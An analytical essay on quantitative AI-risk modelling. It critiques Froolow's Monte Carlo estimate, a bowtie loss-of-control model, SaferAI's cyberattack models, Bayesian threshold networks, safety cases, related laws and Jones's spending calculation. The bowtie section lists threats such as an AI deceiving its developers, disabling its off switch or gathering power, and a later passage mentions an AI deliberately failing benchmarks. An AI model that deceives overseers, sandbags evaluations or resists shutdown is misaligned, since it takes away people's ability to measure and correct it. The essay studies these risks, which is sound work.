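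A two-step example shows why low results are so common. Suppose each of two independent steps has a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, with both values equally likely.

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Each step has an average of 50 per cent, but the median product is 9 per cent because one low answer is enough to make the product low. The mean product is (1 + 9 + 9 + 81) ÷ 4 = 25 per cent, the same as 50 per cent times 50 per cent, so the uncertainty has lowered the median but not the mean. Most of the mean comes from the one case in which both steps are likely.

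### Where the 1.6 per cent comes from

Froolow calculated the essay's headline estimate of 1.6 per cent by converting each of the 5,000 products into odds (a 20 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25), taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converting the result back into a probability. The estimate is therefore neither the median nor the ordinary mean of the products, and it is much more sensitive than the ordinary mean to results close to zero.

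| How the survey answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average each step using odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ordinary mean of the 5,000 products | 9.7% |
| Median of the 5,000 products | just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 products | 1.6% |

Almost all of the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent comes from the choice of average, though Froolow presents it as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. When a reader asked for the ordinary mean of each step, the product of those means was also 9.7 per cent. With ordinary means throughout, the simulation does not change the estimate, just as in the two-step example. It only adds the shape of the distribution.

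Even the shape of the distribution depends on a few respondents. After another reader asked about extreme answers, Froolow removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, and the 1.6 per cent figure rose to about 7 per cent. The essay's other two sets of data also do not support the claim that the risk is probably below 3 per cent. Only 35 to 40 per cent of runs fell below that level when Froolow used the self-described experts alone, or when he used adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers.

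The survey also offers a test of the objection to multiplying steps, because respondents gave an overall estimate as well as one for each of the six steps. The overall estimates averaged 23.2 per cent, and Froolow took their closeness to 18.7 per cent as a sign that people had answered consistently. But the 18.7 per cent comes from averaging the answers for each step across respondents and then multiplying the averages. Multiplying each respondent's six answers first, then averaging the products in the same way as the overall estimates, gives 2.3 per cent.

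The respondents' separate answers therefore implied a risk about ten times lower than the one they stated directly. Missing answers and a few very low products may exaggerate the gap, and some respondents may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind. Still, Soares and Kokotajlo would have predicted such a gap. It could also mean that the direct estimates were too high.

### Mixing answers from different people

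Taking each step's estimate from a different respondent loses the correlation between one person's answers. Someone who expects AI to be easy to align may also expect it to be easy to contain, but the simulation combines that person's optimistic answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next. Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated in this way.

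Carlsmith's reviewers show how much this can matter. Nine of them gave a figure for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and averaging the nine products gives 11.2 per cent. Mixing their answers at random would give a mean of 5.6 per cent, half as much, because it separates answers that came from the same person.

In the two-step example, linking the steps also raises the mean. If the two probabilities are always either both low or both high, their product is either 1 or 81 per cent, and the mean is 41 per cent instead of 25.

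### Which average should guide a decision?

Readers of the essay objected most strongly to using 1.6 per cent as an estimate of the risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an event has a 1 per cent or a 49 per cent chance of happening, and a bet pays $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it does not. The event has a 25 per cent chance overall, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds implies a probability of about 9 per cent, at which the bet appears to lose $11 on average, so anyone who relied on that figure would turn down a good bet.

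The same reasoning applies to precautions, because high-risk cases account for most of the expected harm. If the essay's 5,000 runs represent equally likely possibilities, the overall probability of catastrophe is their mean, 9.7 per cent. About one run in 20 gave a risk of 50 per cent or more, and those runs alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6 per cent.

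The geometric mean is better justified for pooling forecasts. Some forecasters prefer it because averages of odds have often been more accurate than ordinary averages of probabilities. But that would be a reason to pool people's overall estimates, which gave 23.2 per cent in this survey, rather than to average thousands of artificial forecasts that no respondent had made.

Froolow thought funders should find out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and prepare a different strategy for each case, rather than argue about averages. Suppose a buyer learns that the electrics in a new house carry a fire risk of either 1 or 50 per cent a year, depending on which electrician installed them. The buyer should find out who did the work before paying for expensive precautions, since the low-risk house needs hardly any and the high-risk house needs rewiring. Based on the survey, the most useful question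 appeared to be whether people could contain an AI that had begun to seek power.

This is a good argument for research, and a single average would not reveal it. But the argument works only if the distribution describes different ways the world might be, and the survey recorded differences between people. A respondent's percentage does not show whether they think research could settle the question. The spread of answers therefore does not show that most possible worlds are safe.

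Froolow still thought the danger deserved attention. The essay compares 1.6 per cent with the risk of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, which would make most people hesitate. It also argues that most precautions worth taking before the analysis are still worth taking after it.

### A simulation of loss of control

In June 2026 a group of modellers posted a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, that combined a fault tree and an event tree in a "bowtie" diagram. Loss of control is at the centre, six threats that could cause it are on the left, and six possible consequences are on the right. Each threat has a probability of arising by 2070 and two or three barriers that might stop it. The last column of the preprint's table gives the chance that the threat arises multiplied by the chance that every barrier fails.

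| Threat | Chance it arises | Barriers, with chance of failure | Chance of losing control this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment methods 45% | 1.6% |
| AI gathers power and resources | 18% | Tests and audits 50%, international rules 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment methods 45% | 2.7% |
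| AI's values become fixed | 12% | Procedures for changing values 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment methods 45% | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off switch | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, several kill switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | Access controls 45%, international rules 55% | 2.5% |

The modellers added the probabilities of the six paths and got 12.4 per cent. For the simulation, they gave each number in the table a range, such as 35 to 55 per cent for how often alignment methods fail. Over 1,000 runs, the median probability of losing control was 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent.

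That interval is very narrow, mostly because of how the modellers drew the numbers. Carlsmith's reviewers differed by a factor of nearly four million on the same question. The modellers noticed that expert estimates were much more widely spread, but took the narrow interval as a sign that the model was consistent and its results robust.

### Why the interval is so narrow

Independent errors partly cancel when added. Suppose six paths each have a probability of 2 per cent, give or take 0.5 percentage points. If all six errors always go in the same direction, the total is 12 per cent, give or take 3 points. If the errors are independent, some estimates will usually be too high and others too low, so the typical error in the total is 0.5 × √6, or about 1.2 points.

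The simulation treated every number as independent, although many of them describe the same barrier. Alignment methods and limits on computing power each appear in three paths, and monitoring and international rules each appear in two, so these four barriers fill 10 of the 17 places in the table. A single run could set the failure rate of alignment methods at 36 per cent for an AI that improves itself and at 54 per cent for an AI that deceives people. If researchers have been too optimistic about alignment methods, that error affects all three paths. The NRC tells reactor analysts to account for this kind of link between uncertain failure rates.

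In the modellers' sensitivity test, moving the starting probabilities of all six threats together to the bottom of their ranges lowered the risk of losing control to 8.2 per cent, and moving them all to the top raised it to 17.9 per cent. That range is about three times as wide as the published interval, even though the test kept the barriers at their central values.

| What varies | Probability of losing control |
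|---|---|
| Everything, independently (90% interval) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| Alignment methods in all three paths, together | 11.5% to 14.1% |
| All six threats, together | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| All threats and all barriers, together | 4.3% to 30.1% |

The last row sets every input to the lowest value the preprint lists for it, and then to the highest. This range is extreme, since the estimates will not all be wrong in the same direction by the largest possible amount. But the same people chose all the inputs from a small set of publications, so the estimates are likely to share a bias, and a reasonable interval would lie between the first row and the last.

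Besides errors in the failure rates, the barriers could fail together through a common cause, which would raise the central estimate as well as widen the range. In the path where an AI deceives its developers, all three barriers fail in 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 13.5 per cent of cases if they are independent. An AI good enough at deception might defeat correction training, monitoring and alignment methods at once. If the failures overlap as much as their rates allow, all three barriers fail in 45 per cent of cases, and this path's contribution to the total rises from 2.7 to 9 per cent. Making the same change in every path raises the total from 12.4 to about 38 per cent.

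### Borrowed inputs and a misread severity score

The preprint reports that its results agree with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because the modellers took their inputs from many of the same experts. They use one failure rate for alignment methods three times, and support it by citing Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the third premise. That figure is about how hard it is to build one kind of system compared with another, not how often a safety method fails. For several other barriers, they acknowledge that they found no direct figure and inferred one from a general discussion.

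The preprint also gives an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. According to the abstract, this is the severity if people lose control, and it suggests that measures to limit the damage would work in most cases. But the formula in the methods section also includes the probability of losing control. For each consequence, the modellers multiply that probability by the chance that the measures against the consequence fail and by a severity rating, then add the results.

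Using the published inputs, the probability-weighted severity ratings of the six consequences sum to about 14.1 before the probability of losing control is included. Multiplying by that probability, 0.128, gives 1.8, almost the published score of 1.85. The published score therefore already includes the 87 per cent chance that control is never lost, and is a poor measure of how bad a loss of control would be. The 14.1 is not a meaningful score either, because the scale ends at 10. The sum is that high because the modellers added up consequences that can occur together, and the six probabilities total more than 1. The average severity rating, weighted by the probability of each consequence, is about 8.7, close to the top of the scale.

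The interval for severity, 1.75 to 1.96, has a problem too. It extends about 6 per cent either side of the central value, while the interval for the probability of losing control extends about 12 per cent. If every run had multiplied the two as the formula requires, the severity score should have varied at least as much as the probability.

### What more runs cannot change

Neither simulation varies its structure between runs. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* assumes that only one artificial general intelligence matters, as its author acknowledges. If developers build ten and each independently carries a 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40 per cent. The bowtie model, like ASI-PATH, has no path for a gradual loss of control. Adding one with a probability of 5 per cent would bring the total to nearly 18 per cent, well outside the published interval.

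Froolow ran a limited test of the structure by merging some of the steps, leaving four. Very low results became rarer, but the geometric mean hardly changed. This shows that the result does not depend on exactly how a chain is divided. It does not test whether a chain is the right model, and Froolow found no other published model with probabilities for comparison.

One critic suggested building several models with different structures, running a simulation of each and averaging the results, with more weight on the models that experts find more convincing. Suppose a chain like Carlsmith's gives 5 per cent and a model in which survival needs many successes gives 60 per cent. The combined estimate is 32.5 per cent with equal weights and 16 per cent if the chain gets four-fifths of the weight. The choice of weights would then affect the answer more than any single barrier in the bowtie model,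 and the weights would depend on experts' judgement of theories that nobody has been able to test.

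## The 2025 models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Criminals and governments already attack computer systems, and police forces, security companies and government agencies publish figures on the damage. An analyst estimating how much harm AI adds can therefore start from past losses, which Carlsmith and the bowtie modellers could not do. In 2025 the research organisation SaferAI used such figures to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI.

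### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

AI companies usually assess danger by testing what a model can do and adding safeguards once its abilities pass a certain level. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that abilities are only a source of risk. A test score does not show how much harm will follow or how much a safeguard would prevent. SaferAI's method tries to fill that gap in six steps:

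1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The team's categories allowed 560 combinations, so it kept a small set, favouring those that were realistic and common in past data.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who have no useful AI. This is the baseline.
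4. Choose a benchmark that can indicate how much an AI would change each factor.
5. Ask experts what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit distributions to the answers and run a Monte Carlo simulation. The rise above the baseline is the harm that AI adds.

The table shows the calculation with invented figures.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
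|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $90 million | 4.5 |

No single factor more than doubles, but the expected damage rises 4.5-fold because the ratios multiply.

A security specialist reviewed each baseline. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model it gave to one of them, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. This is a small test, but nobody could run it on the failure rates in the bowtie model, because no specialist knows the right values.

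Each run of the simulation takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves the links between one person's answers that Froolow's simulation broke.

### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, they estimated the yearly damage with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two security benchmarks. The best AI of October 2025 solved 55 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5 per cent in the other.

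Experts were hard to find, and only nine of the 43 the team approached agreed to take part. All nine worked on the same scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Each expert estimated ten values at five levels of AI ability, gave a range for each of the 50 estimates, and revised them after a discussion. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

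For the other eight scenarios, the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five security specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because such differences multiply, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high.

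The human experts also became less certain as the AI in the question became more capable, as one would expect for abilities nobody had yet observed. The simulated experts did not, and they sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI. Some human answers were flawed too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability.

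### Results of the nine models

The best AI of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in email fraud by amateurs. The hypothetical AI raised the estimates further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios, so a company that watched only for more frequent attacks could miss a rise in their success rate.

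In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage was lower with the AI of 2025 than without any. The simulated experts gave the reason that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the way the method turns a range into an average. For quantities, it uses this formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

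Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 200, which gives an average of 40. A simulated expert's estimate for AI-assisted attacks raises the most likely value to 12 but has a range of only 5 to 25, so the average drops to 13. The modelled damage falls by two-thirds, even though the estimate has AI helping the attacker, because the narrower range excludes the rare expensive attacks.

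Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers in decisions. They published the numbers so that other specialists could identify the ones they dispute. The results are also a year old, and at the rates METR has measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled two to four times since then.

### Which way the estimates err

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported from their workshop that many AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of the possible harm. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but never that it is acceptable. If a regulator's limit is $1 billion a year, an estimate of at least $2 billion shows that the risk exceeds the limit, but an estimate of at least $400 million doesn't show whether it does.

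Rare disasters are another reason to expect underestimates. If 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $1 billion, the average is about $10 million, a hundred times the cost of a typical attack. Experts who picture a typical attack will greatly underestimate the average damage. SaferAI's team recommends modelling such extremes separately.

Two of the team's assumptions could make the estimate for a single scenario too high, even though the nine scenarios together leave out much of the total risk. The team assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, with none of its developer's safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their protection in response.

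Dependence between the parameters is harder to deal with. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might be linked, or 10 pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. Most current models treat all the parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. SaferAI's models include some links, since experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, but they do not account for a higher success rate attracting more attackers.

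Ignoring such a link makes the estimate too low, as it did for containment and goal safety in ASI-PATH. But estimating all 45 links would require still more guesses, and the workshop participants doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when the data are poor.

### Checking a model before the disaster

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against records of past events, as insurers can with a flood model, and waiting for such events would defeat the model's purpose. The workshop discussed partial checks instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure the difference AI makes when people do a task, and they can compare the result with one number in the model. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such studies begin.

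Models of cybercrime can also be checked against yearly damage figures. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the figures do not rise, something in the model is probably wrong. The check is limited because AI, attackers and defences all change at once, which makes a rise in losses hard to attribute. A baseline will also become harder to measure as AI becomes a normal part of attackers' work.

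Several models of the same danger may be more useful than one. Two models could disagree widely about the yearly damage and still rank the available precautions in the same order. That would be enough for someone deciding what to fund first, but not for a regulator who must decide whether a limit has been passed.

### A Bayesian network for thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from that regulator's question and uses email fraud and similar deception as its case study. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities for each combination of its causes' values. When new evidence arrives about one variable, the analyst can recalculate the probabilities of the others.

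Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new AI is highly capable. The chance that the harm exceeds the threshold is 40 per cent if it is and 5 per cent if it is not. The overall chance is (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 15.5 per cent. The developer then runs a test that a highly capable AI passes 80 per cent of the time and a weaker one 20 per cent of the time.

| Test result | Chance that the AI is highly capable | Chance of passing the threshold |
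|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 30% | 15.5% |
| Passes | 63% | 27% |
| Fails | 10% | 8% |

If the rule is to pause deployment at 20 per cent, a pass triggers the pause. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but to follow one type of attack from start to finish. The threshold model covers the wider system, including defences, so an analyst can ask whether better defences would bring the risk back below the threshold.

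The approach has two limitations. If a variable has ten yes-or-no causes, its table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and there are no data for most of them. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, so it cannot show attackers and defenders reacting to each other over time.

### Bands instead of single probabilities

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and cables, and combine their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody can yet divide a modern AI into parts this way. The AI may also change when its developer retrains it, and it may fail in ways nobody has listed. The paper compares modelling such an AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

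The search through an AI's capabilities, knowledge and possible actions, which could reveal routes missing from ASI-PATH, comes from their framework. Assessors trace each danger forwards from an ability to a harm, and backwards from a harm to the abilities it would require. They consider incompetence as well as competence, because an AI that runs a water supply badly can also do damage.

For each danger, assessors choose a band of likelihood and a band of severity, each covering roughly an order of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A band such as "between 1 and 10 per cent" suits a subject without failure data because it implies less precision than a figure of 4 per cent. However, bands widen quickly when analysts multiply them. If the chance that an AI has a dangerous ability, the chance that somebody misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm each lie between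 1 and 10 per cent, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. Assessors must still use judgement to choose the bands, and a regulator whose threshold falls inside the final band learns little from it.

### Proofs, probabilities and safety cases

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that each combines deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates for other risks. A deterministic guarantee means that a system must withstand a specified accident, however improbable. They recommend the same combination for AI.

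A guarantee is attractive for superintelligence because it would remove the need for a probability that nobody can estimate. But nobody knows how to give such a guarantee, because developers produce a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well and have no complete account of how it works. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI. Even a valid proof would depend on its assumptions, such as a correct description of what counts as safe, so Ord's question about the chance of a flawed argument would still apply.

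Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe can instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their safety policies. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones, such as "the developer has identified the main hazards and estimated their risks", and a risk model can supply evidence for a claim like that. A safety case cannot replace a risk model, because its purpose is to support one conclusion, not to find every way harm could occur.

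A safety case that rests on many claims requires very high confidence in each one. If the main claim depends on 20 independent claims, and the developer is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that all 20 are true is only about 82 per cent. The developer would need to be about 99.95 per cent sure of each claim to be 99 per cent sure of them all. By comparison, American aviation rules require failures that prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

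### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act already gives developers of the most advanced AI legal reasons to assess these risks. It places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice describes how to meet those duties. Companies that sign the Code agree to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify the methods and that experts disagree about them. Two companies could therefore reach very different figures for the same risk and both claim to have followed the Code. The Code's list of systemic risks includes loss of control, for which no tested quantitative method exists.

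California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and precautions. Jackson and colleagues summarize the law's definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not the probability at which a developer must act. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to report critical safety incidents, which could provide some of the records that a precursor analysis needs.

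### The six steps applied to superintelligence

Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to loss of control, because that also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and a superintelligence would change each step in the sequence.

SaferAI's team chose attack scenarios mainly by how common the attacks had been in the past, reasoning that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small share of the total over the next 12 months. Assessors could not do this for superintelligence, because every scenario is new. They would instead have to identify scenarios from what the system could do.

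Breaking a scenario into factors still works, as ASI-PATH and Carlsmith's premises show, but the formula has to change. Multiplying attackers, attempts, success rate and damage gives an average yearly loss, which suits harms that recur. With 1,000 attempts a year and a one in 1,000 chance of success each time, the formula predicts an average of one success a year. If the first success ends human control for good, the chance of at least one success is more useful, and it is about 63 per cent if the attempts are independent. A public catalogue of attackers' methods also helped the team choose the steps for cyberattacks, but no equivalent exists for loss of control.

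The third step fails outright. SaferAI's team acknowledges that loss of control has no baseline, since AI cannot escape human control in a world without AI. Experts therefore have to supply the whole figure for superintelligence themselves, whereas for cybercrime they adjust a measured quantity. If they agree that AI triples a loss of $20 million, the estimate is $60 million, and if they are wrong by a factor of two, the true figure is still between $30 million and $120 million.

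Benchmarks could still indicate how close today's AI is to particular abilities, such as evading shutdown, but like METR's time horizon, they cannot measure superintelligence itself. An AI might also deliberately do badly on them. Murray and colleagues warn that every risk model that relies on its scores would then underestimate the risk at once, a common-cause failure in the evidence. In the threshold example, suppose a highly capable AI hid its ability and passed the test only 20 per cent of the time, like a weaker one. A fail would then be no evidence of weakness, so the correct estimate would stay at 15.5 per cent, while the analyst's would fall to 8 per cent.

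Elicitation can be used for any question, but in this case it worked best where experts knew the subject. Security specialists have seen how attacks succeed and fail, yet even they disagreed more about quantities when the questions involved more capable AI. The 2022 tournament found an eightfold gap between estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Simulated experts would make elicitation cheaper, but the workshop's participants thought it circular to ask AI to estimate the danger of AI. This problem would get worse if the systems became aware of how people used their answers.

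The arithmetic of the last step needs no change, and drawing from one expert at a time would improve on some earlier estimates. Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's and Goertzel's positions equal weight, averaged the two experts' numbers for each condition, and got a 26 per cent risk of catastrophe. Keeping each expert's numbers together gives 51 per cent in half the runs and 10 per cent in the other half, an average of about 31 per cent. The simulation would also show the experts' disagreement as two separate peaks.

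## Jones's calculation of how much to spend on AI risk

To decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, a government needs more than an estimate of its probability. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, tried to calculate a budget for reducing AI risk with the methods that American regulators use for road safety and air pollution. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) concludes that in most of the cases he examined, the United States could justify spending at least 1 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) each year. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

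### The value of a statistical life

Regulators compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it prevents by using the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains this value with an example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. The figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

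Jones valued a statistical life at $10 million. Official US values are now higher. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives $14.2 million for 2025. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

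If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. The $100,000 figure assumes that people who would pay $100 to avoid a small risk would pay $100,000 to avoid a risk a thousand times as large, although few could afford to.

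Jones supports the large numbers by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, and the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones does not claim that 4 per cent was the right amount, and he notes that the pandemic was short. The evidence was also much better for Covid-19 than it is for AI, since the virus was already causing deaths and people knew that keeping apart would slow its spread.

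### The model and its results

In Jones's model, people give up some consumption now to reduce a single extinction risk at the end of a roughly ten-year period. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. In the baseline case, spending a total of one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and spending a second year's GDP removes half of what is left of that part.

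| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline inputs, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Halving the initial risk lowers the budget to 8.3 per cent, and doubling the risk raises it to 23.2 per cent. These figures ignore future generations. Counting one as large as the present population raises the baseline budget to 29.5 per cent.

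Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10 million runs, drawing each input from its range with every value equally likely. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in about 33 per cent.

In Jones's model, the best budget is zero when the risk is very low or when spending does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate test that multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. In the baseline case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3.

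### An apparent error in the units

In a simple dollar comparison, the baseline budget costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth. It would cost each person about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years, and reduce their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The budget adds up to 158 per cent of one year's GDP, whereas the United States gave up 4 per cent of a year's GDP in response to a similar mortality risk from Covid-19.

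The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures income by the decade but values a life in years of consumption, so a life counts for ten times too much. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner warned of a similar mistake in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). He points out that planners preparing for tsunamis must compare the yearly cost of protection with the yearly expected loss, not with the total.

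With consistent units, the factor of 10 drops out of Jones's test. The baseline product becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best budget is zero, as it would be in most of the simulation's runs. The budgets above would be justified only if the risk were ten times as high: 5 per cent within the decade for spending 8.3 per cent of GDP a year, and 10 per cent for spending 15.8 per cent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, but those estimates were not limited to a single decade.

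The case for a very large budget therefore holds for people who expect a risk of that size soon. For a risk of 1 per cent, it holds only if safety spending works better than Jones assumed. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still recommends spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, and Gilson repeats the average of about 8 per cent.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar figure with different assumptions. It finds that even at a risk of about 1 per cent, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year. In the model, AI that goes well makes the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, so people have far more to lose. The model also assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, which no known measure would do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's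 assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining what it would gain by harming or helping them.

### Why only the mean probability matters

Critics often object that nobody knows whether the risk is 0.01 per cent or 5 per cent. That uncertainty does not in itself prevent an expected-value calculation. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *r* the fraction of it that a measure would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the cost of the measure. The net benefit is:

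*p* × *r* × *L* − *C*

If only *p* is uncertain, the analyst calculates the net benefit for each possible value of *p* and averages the results. Since *r*, *L* and *C* are fixed, the average is the mean of *p* multiplied by *r* and *L*, minus *C*. Two sets of beliefs about *p* with the same mean therefore give the same answer, even if one is more spread out than the other.

For example, suppose a measure costs $30 billion and is worth $400 billion for every percentage point of initial risk.

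| Possible risk | Chance that this is the true risk | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | $4 billion | −$26 billion |
| 5% | 10% | $2,000 billion | $1,970 billion |
| Mean: 0.509% | | $204 billion | $174 billion |

The measure is worth buying even though it is probably a waste of money, for the same reason that people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The warning in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" therefore does not apply to this kind of decision.

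Jones found the best budget for each run of his simulation as if the inputs were known, and then averaged the budgets. That average can differ from the best budget for a government that has to choose before it knows the risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent. In his model the best budgets for those risks are zero and 23.2 per cent of GDP, which average 11.6 per cent. But the government should act on the mean risk of 1 per cent, for which the model's best budget is 15.8 per cent.

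Running the model over a wide range of risks does not show which range is right, so Jones still had to assume one. He treated every risk between zero and 2 per cent as equally likely, which fixes the mean at 1 per cent. When he extended the range to 10 per cent, the average budget rose from 8.1 to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

### When the mean is not enough

The spread of possible risks matters if people can learn more before making an irreversible choice. Suppose that deploying an AI gains 10 units if it is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe. The chance that it is unsafe is equally likely to be 1 or 15 per cent, so the average is 8 per cent. Deploying now gains (0.92 × 10) − (0.08 × 100) = 1.2 units on average. If developers first find out which figure is correct, they can deploy only in the safer case, where the expected gain is 8.9 units. Since that case has an even chance, waiting gains 4.45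 units on average, minus any loss from the delay. If everyone already knew that the risk was exactly 8 per cent, they would have no reason to wait. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology when its harms are irreversible.

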